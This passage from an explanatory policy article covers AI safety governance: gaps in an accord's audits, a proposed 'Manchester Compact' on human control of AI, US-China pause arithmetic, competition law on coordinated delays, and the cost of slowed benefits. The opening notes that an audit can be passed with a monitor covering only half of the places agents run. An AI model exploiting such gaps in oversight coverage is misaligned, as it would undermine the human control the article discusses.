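Under the accord, no audit finding automatically stops a release. A company should fix any problem found, but it has no deadline and can keep training a stronger model in the meantime. The auditor assesses whether the existing controls work, not whether they are enough for the model. A company could pass with an excellent monitor that covers only half of the places where its agents run.

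### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

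Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback of this order is that countries may take years to agree on principles and then still have to implement them, while a national law on reporting incidents could start producing evidence during the negotiations. Unlike the accord, however, the compact could cover companies in several countries because it would be an agreement among governments. Its value will depend on whether governments commit to specific checks or only to the principle of human control, which few of them would oppose.

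### Rivalry with China

Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls can help preserve that lead.

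Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a complete six-week halt by American developers would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The United States could keep its lead through one such halt, but not through the extra "year or two" that Amodei believes would greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time without losing the lead, the United States would have to slow China down or reach an agreement with it.

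The AI Futures Project draws a more radical conclusion from similar facts. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The two countries would then negotiate. If China refused an agreement, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. But Chinese developers could catch up during the talks, which would leave the United States with less to offer.

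The two sides disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If one more year of research would make advanced AI safe, the present lead and stricter export controls might provide most of that time, but no plausible lead is long enough if the research would take ten years.

The prospects for an agreement are uncertain. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But in September the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each country learn about dangers that might persuade it to slow down later, though it doesn't itself slow development.

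### Competition law and the leading companies

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat them as a cartel even if they wanted to improve safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

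A law could avoid much of this problem. If a statute required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. A government could also authorise specific kinds of cooperation. Companies run less legal risk by sharing methods for testing models than by discussing release dates.

A related worry is that the leading companies would benefit from slowing down together. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for them to do safety work without giving up a commercial lead, which he considers an advantage. A smaller competitor might be suspicious of that arrangement.

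Whether the leaders would gain depends on the rule. Fixed costs, such as paying for embedded evaluators and regular risk assessments, are a heavier burden for small companies, so they protect large ones. But a waiting period that applies only to frontier models holds back the leader while others catch up. Lawmakers could therefore limit the harm to competition by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier, as long as those models aren't dangerous in some other way.

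Mowshowitz objects to relying on the leading companies for a different reason. Anthropic hopes to improve the whole industry by showing that responsible practices can succeed commercially, and Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. To stay in the lead, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Mowshowitz argues that this trade-off is a bad one if even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei's approach makes more sense if careful development can make the risks very small, as he believes.

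### The cost of lost benefits

Slower progress also delays the benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for patients like him, even a short delay could be fatal.

The loss may be smaller than the length of the delay suggests. People can keep using today's models while developers hold back the next one. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test in clinical trials, finding others six weeks later may make little difference to patients. If trials have room for every new drug, though, cures could arrive up to six weeks late. And if Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, it probably postpones most useful ones by about the same amount.

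A delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the probability of a catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > benefits lost.

Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 months of AI's benefits. A delay that lost six weeks (about 1.5 months) of those benefits would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.15 percentage points. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be will choose very different numbers. The reduction could easily be large enough if developers use the six weeks to finish a control that would prevent a disaster. But if the control needs six months and developers go ahead without it after six weeks, patients who could have benefited from AI may have waited for almost nothing.
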